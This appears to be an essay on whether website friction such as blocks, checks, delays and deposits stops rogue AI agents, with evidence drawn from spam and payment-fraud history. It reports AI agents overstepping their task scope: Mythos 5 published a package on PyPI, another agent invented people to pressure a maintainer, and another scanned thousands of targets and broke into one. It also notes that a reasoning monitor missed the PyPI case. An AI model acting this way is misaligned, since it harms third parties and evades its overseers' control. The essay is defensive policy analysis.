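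### Is security the real reason?

The banks have the strongest security case for blocking agents. An agent could misunderstand a request and transfer money to the wrong person, or follow hidden instructions on a web page, and the customer might not get the money back. But this is a stronger reason to stop agents from making payments than from reading a balance. A bank with separate permissions for each could allow reading and forbid paying, as in the earlier OAuth example.

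Amazon would have a commercial reason to block Muse even if Muse were perfectly secure. It launched its own agents in 2025, and in May 2026 it put an assistant called Alexa for Shopping into its search bar, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). If a customer lets Muse choose a product, Amazon has less chance to influence the choice through its own assistant or paid advertising. Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, expects advertising margins to fall as AI works for users instead of advertisers.

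Amazon's security concerns may still be real, since a company can have two genuine reasons for the same policy. Chaffer takes the concerns seriously, partly because Cloudflare has reported that Perplexity disguised its bots to get around blocks.

One test of how much security matters in a company's decision to block agents is whether it would admit a competitor's agent that met a clear security standard. Amazon's position suggests it might not. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision about whether to take part. Under the second condition, Amazon could still refuse an agent that met all its security requirements. Yelp's policy is plainly commercial, because buying a data licence doesn't make an agent safer.

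TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports in its headline that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. That would be consistent with both applying one security rule to everyone and protecting Amazon's own assistant from every major competitor.

Amazon objects to conduct similar to its own, such as its heavy crawling of the donor database mentioned earlier. But the database's owner could at least see that the crawler was Amazon's, whereas Amazon says Muse didn't identify itself.

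### Agents that answer to their users

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that the problem comes from who controls the agent. A platform agent serves the company that runs it, while an agent advocate would act only for its user and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud.

They expect platform agents to learn far more about people than today's websites do. Such an agent could use that knowledge to steer the user towards products from companies that pay its owner. After several years, the user might find it hard to switch, because a new agent would know nothing about them. An agent advocate could compare shops for the user, detect attempts to track them and get them what they wanted from a platform without its adverts.

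If every site could refuse all agents except its own and its partners', agent advocates would have little chance. A person running a free agent at home can't negotiate access the way Meta can with Walmart. Chaffer calls the result "agentic inequality", where agents with the same authority from their users can do different things because companies control their access. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competition, along with open standards and broad public access to computing power and independent AI models.

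This isn't an argument for forcing Amazon to admit Meta's Muse. That would mostly move power from one large company to another, since Meta is one of the platforms Kapoor and colleagues worry about. Comet is a less clear case because it runs on the user's computer but depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers.

Website owners can reply that they pay for the service and deserve a say in who uses it. An agent that removes adverts helps the reader but cuts the income that paid for the article. If most readers used such agents, many free sites would have to charge or close. Owners also have to deal with disputed orders and stolen accounts, even if the agent was at fault.

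The argument about adverts is strongest for sites that give their content away. A shop still makes money when an agent buys something, and a bank's customer has a legitimate interest in using their own account. It would be reasonable to let publishers refuse or charge agents, while requiring dominant shops to treat rival agents as they treat their own. The rival agents would have to identify themselves and act within limits set by their users. Regulators would need to check shops' security requirements, because a shop could write them so that only its own agent qualified.

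### What protection do these blocks give against rogue agents?

These companies said they blocked agents mostly because of concerns about customers' accounts, undisclosed access and payment for data. None seems to have done it chiefly to stop rogue agents, so any protection against them is a side effect, and it varies a lot from one site to another.

The banks' blocks probably help most, because they keep a runaway agent from getting into an account and emptying it. They could also stop a rogue agent with a stolen password if the bank recognised the agent as software. Delta's policy could prevent a faulty agent from buying the same ticket many times.

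Blocking agents from a shop or a news site does much less. An ownerless agent needs computing power, which Amazon sells through its cloud business, not through the shop that blocked Muse. The reported blocks also don't cover publishing software or opening email accounts, which were the important steps in the PyPI incident.

If Muse really didn't identify itself, Amazon's experience is some evidence that websites can detect undeclared agents. But Muse is a popular product from one known company, so Amazon probably had many similar visits to learn from. A single rogue agent on somebody's home computer would be harder to recognise.

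Commercial blocks may also make rogue agents harder to find. In November 2025 Amazon listed two more of OpenAI's bots in robots.txt, which was easy because their names were known. Muse didn't identify itself and had access until Amazon found another way to block it. Agent companies could reasonably conclude that their agents will keep access longer if they don't identify themselves. If more agents went unidentified, sites would have a harder time telling rogue agents from the assistants that ordinary shoppers use.

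Marro and colleagues propose that a site admit agents that follow its published rules. This would give agent companies a reason to be open, but the researchers accept that not every site will want to do it. A shop, for example, would have to admit some well-behaved agents that compete with its own.

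## Does friction stop rogue agents or only honest ones?

Companies find it easier to shut out a well-known assistant like Muse than an agent nobody has heard of. The most serious objection to friction is that this will always be so. It makes three claims:

- Well-behaved agents stop at a barrier, while rogue ones look for a way past it.
- If one service becomes too difficult, a rogue agent can use another.
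- Agents put up with delays that would drive people away.

If all three are true, friction mostly burdens people and well-behaved agents, and rogue agents carry on much as before.

### Do rogue agents ignore every barrier?

The same model may stop in one situation and carry on in another, so rogue agents are less uniform than the objection assumes. In replays of the PyPI incident, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier, and in none without a reminder.

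A website's notices would probably work less well than an operator's, because a website lacks the operator's authority over the agent. Still, the banner Anthropic tested on Opus 4.7 cut the rate of unauthorised actions by two thirds. Both results suggest that a warning should appear immediately before the harmful step.

A long delay earlier in the process doesn't seem to have the same effect. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to about 88 percent of answers. By the time it published the package, after spending hundreds of actions on sign-up requirements, it almost never did.

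Barriers change the mix of agents that get in. In the earlier CAPTCHA example, the site let in only agents willing to ignore its restrictions, but it let in about seven of them instead of ten. The changed mix makes things worse only if the site treats passing the test as a sign that an agent is trustworthy and gives those seven more freedom.

The larger problem in that example is that the site turned away 90 honest agents to stop three others. Galilee and colleagues describe one way to turn away fewer honest agents. A site that already knows the person behind an agent can issue an anonymous token, which the agent can show to other sites to get in with less friction. A rogue agent using somebody's established account might get such a token too.

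### Did abuse fall or only move?

There is little direct evidence on whether rogue agents move to another service when one adds a check, but spammers and fraudsters have faced the same choice for years. For much of 2007 and 2008, web addresses ending in .cn, China's national domain, cost one yuan each, or 10 to 15 US cents, and spammers used them heavily. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began to require paper documents, and the lowest price rose to about $10.

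Liu, Levchenko and colleagues (2011), in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, found that spammers almost stopped registering .cn addresses within days. They moved to .ru, Russia's domain, where registrations reached the old .cn level by mid-January, and the total volume of spam didn't change.

Something similar happened after Freenom, a company that gave away addresses in five national domains, stopped accepting registrations in 2023. Krebs on Security (2023) reported a steep fall in phishing sites, which imitate real companies to steal passwords, on Freenom's domains. But phishers found other cheap addresses. Domain Name Wire (2024) gives figures from the consultancy Interisle for the following year. The share of domains reported for phishing that used new domain endings rose from 25 to 42 percent. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing Freenom's addresses increases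 everyone else's share. The number of phishing sites on subdomains, such as free blog addresses, rose by 51 percent, which is better evidence that phishers moved.

Shutting down criminal services has had more effect, though not for long. Booters are websites that let customers knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic, for as little as a few dollars a month. In December 2022 police seized the domains of the 48 largest. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the seized sites returned, typically within a day, but that their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for about six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect on the number of attacks.

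The drop in visitors shows that moving can hurt a site even when its replacement appears overnight. Some customers probably couldn't find the new addresses, and others had become afraid of the police. Agents might recover faster because they can search widely. In one of the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one.

Payments provide the best evidence for acting together. Since 2020 the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the European Union and three neighbouring countries, has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments. Customers typically confirm a purchase with a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025), card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require this check. Foreign sellers may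 be riskier for other reasons, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

Fraudsters adapted here as well. Total payment fraud in the EEA rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it remained about 0.002 percent of the money transferred. Much of the fraud now involves scams that persuade customers to authorise a payment themselves. Similarly, the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests invented people to put pressure on a maintainer. Stronger technical checks may lead more agents to try persuading a human.

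### Why some services stay open

Suppose ten companies rent out servers, and 100 rogue agents each try to rent one. Nine of the companies add a check that 80 of the agents can't pass. Those 80 go to the tenth company, so all 100 agents still get a server. If the tenth company adds the check too, only 20 get one.

A check that stops 80 of 100 agents at one company may not stop the same 80 at the next. If every agent has an independent 20 percent chance of passing at each of ten companies, an agent that tries all ten has an 89 percent chance of getting into at least one. Companies therefore need to require something the agent lacks everywhere, such as a legal identity, or tell one another about suspicious attempts. Sharing that information would help against rogue agents, but a customer wrongly refused by one company could then lose access to all ten.

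The tenth company has a good commercial reason to hold out, since it gains the customers that the others turn away. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* estimates that malicious buyers bought at least 10 percent, and perhaps 20 percent, of the nearly 85 million generic domains (web addresses with endings not tied to a country, such as .com) registered in 2025. Abuse is concentrated, so a few sellers could lose far more than a fifth of their new business by refusing these buyers.

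Honest customers also prefer sellers that ask fewer questions. A company with a cheap, simple sign-up may therefore unintentionally attract many rogue agents. Spamhaus, which tracks spam and malicious domains, warns that registries with the lowest prices are now prime targets.

Governments can remove the advantage of skipping checks by requiring them of every seller, as the EEA did for payments. A less intrusive approach is to judge companies by results. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) recommends that hosting companies keep their abuse rates below agreed thresholds, with independent researchers monitoring the rates. A company could then choose its own checks, as long as they kept abuse below the threshold.

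Services can also refuse customers who come through a lax supplier. PyPI already blocks some disposable email providers. A longer blocklist would have made Mythos 5's search harder, but it would also have turned away more people who use disposable addresses for privacy.

### Would banning ownerless agents drive them to crime?

A government could go further and forbid companies to deal with any agent that has no owner. Dean Ball objects in Hyperdimensional that a full ban would leave such agents with only criminal income. Even without a ban, they would be tempted by crime, which sometimes pays much better than ordinary online work. Ball expects competition to push the price of that work down until it barely covers an agent's costs.

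The argument is persuasive for agents that can switch to crime. But some agents would fail at crime, and training might keep others from trying it. Those agents would run out of money and stop, which is what supporters of a ban want.

Lawful income also helps ownerless agents persist by letting them meet the break-even condition described earlier, and any surplus can pay for copies. Ball considers the cost of computing the only built-in limit on how far they can multiply. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent released for harmless purposes may drift into crime if it discovers that crime pays better. If Ball is right about the relative earnings, permission to work won't prevent this by itself. The agent must also have something to lose, which is why Ball wants identifiers and a blacklist. That system doesn't exist yet, which weakens the case for legal access.

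As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 ownerless agents, 100 of which already live by crime. Under a ban, a tenth of the 900 lawful agents turn to crime and the rest shut down, which leaves 190 criminal agents. If lawful work stays legal and only 5 percent of the 900 turn to crime, there are 145. But if the lawful agents use their earnings to grow to 3,600 and 5 percent of those turn to crime, there are 280, more than under the ban. (These figures leave out copying by the criminal agents.) Ball's policy of legal access is therefore safer only if something else stops lawful agents from multiplying.

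Qu and colleagues discuss a limited legal status that could provide such a brake. An ownerless agent could be sued and fined, and would have to carry insurance or post a bond. Requiring a separate bond for every copy would let the agent earn a living but make it expensive to run many copies. Companies would have to refuse to provide servers to copies without a bond, so this plan would need the same cooperation between sellers as any other check.

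### What imperfect friction can still do

A one-day wait is little trouble for a single patient agent, but it can greatly slow one that is trying to copy itself. If every copy could start another each hour, one agent would become nearly 17 million in a day, provided it had the money. If every copy had to wait a day for a new account, there would be two after a day and 128 after a week. The slower growth gives people time to notice and respond while there are few copies to remove.

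This benefit could last, because a more capable agent can't shorten a fixed waiting period, but it can prepare in advance. Spammers kept using .cn addresses for six weeks after they stopped registering them, apparently because they had built up a stock. Agents could get around a waiting period on new accounts in the same way, unless unused accounts expired or each new server had its own wait.

Obstacles can also make an agent visible, as when one agent's workaround for GitHub's restrictions alerted AISI. But this only helps if someone is watching, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion. Automated monitors can help, though Anthropic found that a monitor that examined models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5 had concluded in its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's newer monitors,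 which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in its tests.

As agents improve, they will fail fewer tests, so failed tests will expose fewer of them. Checks that create a record even when the agent passes, such as requiring a deposit or a named customer, should therefore help detect agents for longer than puzzles will.

Friction also makes each copy more expensive. Liu and colleagues concluded that spammers are sensitive to price, and that a higher minimum price for domains worldwide would probably deter them, at some cost to every other buyer. A charge will keep deterring agents only if it keeps up with what they can earn. Puzzles cost less to solve as AI gets cheaper, while a $20 deposit stays the same. Neither puzzles nor deposits affect an agent that runs on stolen computers.

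Finally, a delay helps defenders only if they can finish their work before it ends. In 2010 the domain seller eNom began suspending illegal online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues identified 1,223 pharmacy domains there that spammers had advertised, and eNom suspended 67 percent of them. The suspensions hurt the spammers, but an earlier study had found that such domains were typically in use for less than six days, so suspending them after a week would have had little effect.

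Holding new packages for a few hours, as suggested earlier, would be enough to catch one like Mythos 5's. If agents learn to write malicious code that scanners miss, a hold of any length will be much less useful.

### Ten seconds for everyone or five minutes for a few

A 10-second test on a billion page visits would take people about 2.8 million hours. A five-minute check on a million account openings would take about 83,000 hours, or 3% as much. The table shows how each would affect different visitors.

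| Visitor | 10-second test on every page | Five-minute check on every new account |
|---|---|---|
| Person who reads 20 pages a day | About 20 hours a year | Five minutes per account |
| Scraper that reads a million pages | About 2,800 hours of work | No effect |
| Rogue agent that reads 50 pages and opens one account | About eight minutes | Five minutes |
| Rogue agent that reads 50 pages using a stolen login | About eight minutes | No effect |

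The page test delays the rogue agent slightly more, but an eight-minute delay costs only about 14 cents if the agent costs a dollar an hour to run. What the check requires matters much more than how long it takes. A ten-second check allows only a small puzzle, which a good agent may solve. In five minutes, a service can confirm a phone number, take a deposit or verify a customer's identity. Each of these may be impossible for an agent. Mythos 5, for example, could not get a phone number.

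The check on new accounts would also shut out fewer people. If 2% of honest users' attempts failed, the page test would block 20 million visits and the account check would block 20,000 sign-ups. Being refused an account can matter more than being refused a page, so those 20,000 people would still need another way to apply.

The same reasoning can decide which actions deserve a check at all. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that are harmful, $h$ the average damage when one succeeds, $s$ the share of harmful attempts that the check stops for good, and $c$ its cost to each honest user. If harmful attempts are rare, the check is worthwhile when

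$$q \cdot s \cdot h > c$$

Suppose people's time is worth $20 an hour. A ten-second test on each page visit then costs about 5.6 cents. If one visit in a million causes $100 of damage, even a perfect test saves only a hundredth of a cent per visit. Now suppose one in a thousand new publishing accounts causes $10,000 of damage, and a five-minute check permanently stops a fifth of those harmful accounts. The check saves $2 per new account and costs $1.67, so it is barely worthwhile.

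Displacement can reverse that result. If half of the agents that the check stopped went on to publish elsewhere, the saving would fall to $1. The repository's operators might still think the check worked, because the damage would happen to another repository's users.

Friction should therefore increase with the consequences of an action. Reading could stay almost frictionless, while publishing software, renting large amounts of computing and moving money would involve more friction. This would also make it easier for companies to cooperate, because far fewer of them host software packages or rent out servers than publish web pages.

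### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

Grading friction by consequence depends on a service recognising which actions are consequential, but an agent can assemble a harmful plan from steps that look trivial. When Anthropic's researchers asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing despite some chance that its target was real, it answered that registering a throwaway account "isn't the harmful act itself". That was true, and it would have been true of the email address as well.

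This objection isn't decisive in the PyPI case, because the plan eventually required publishing a package. A check at that point would have applied however innocent the earlier steps looked. The objection is stronger when no single step is large. An agent could rent 50 small servers from 50 companies and stay below each company's threshold. The EBA reports that payment fraudsters often target transactions exempt from strong authentication, which suggests that this concern is realistic.

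A service can respond by tracking each account's total activity. It might allow an account one small server without questions but ask for more information at the fifth, or add up a month's payments instead of judging each one separately. This works within one company, as long as the agent can't easily open more accounts. Catching the 50 servers at 50 companies would require those companies to share customer records, which would expose every customer's purchases to find a few agents.

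The agent's operator and the company providing its model can recognise such a plan more easily than a website can. PyPI could see only a registration and some uploads, but Anthropic had a record of all 1,881 actions, including the agent's stated purpose. Monitoring the full record can catch a plan whose separate steps would pass every website's checks. No operator or model provider can monitor an ownerless agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model, so the companies that rent it servers or publish its code would have to rely on their own checks.
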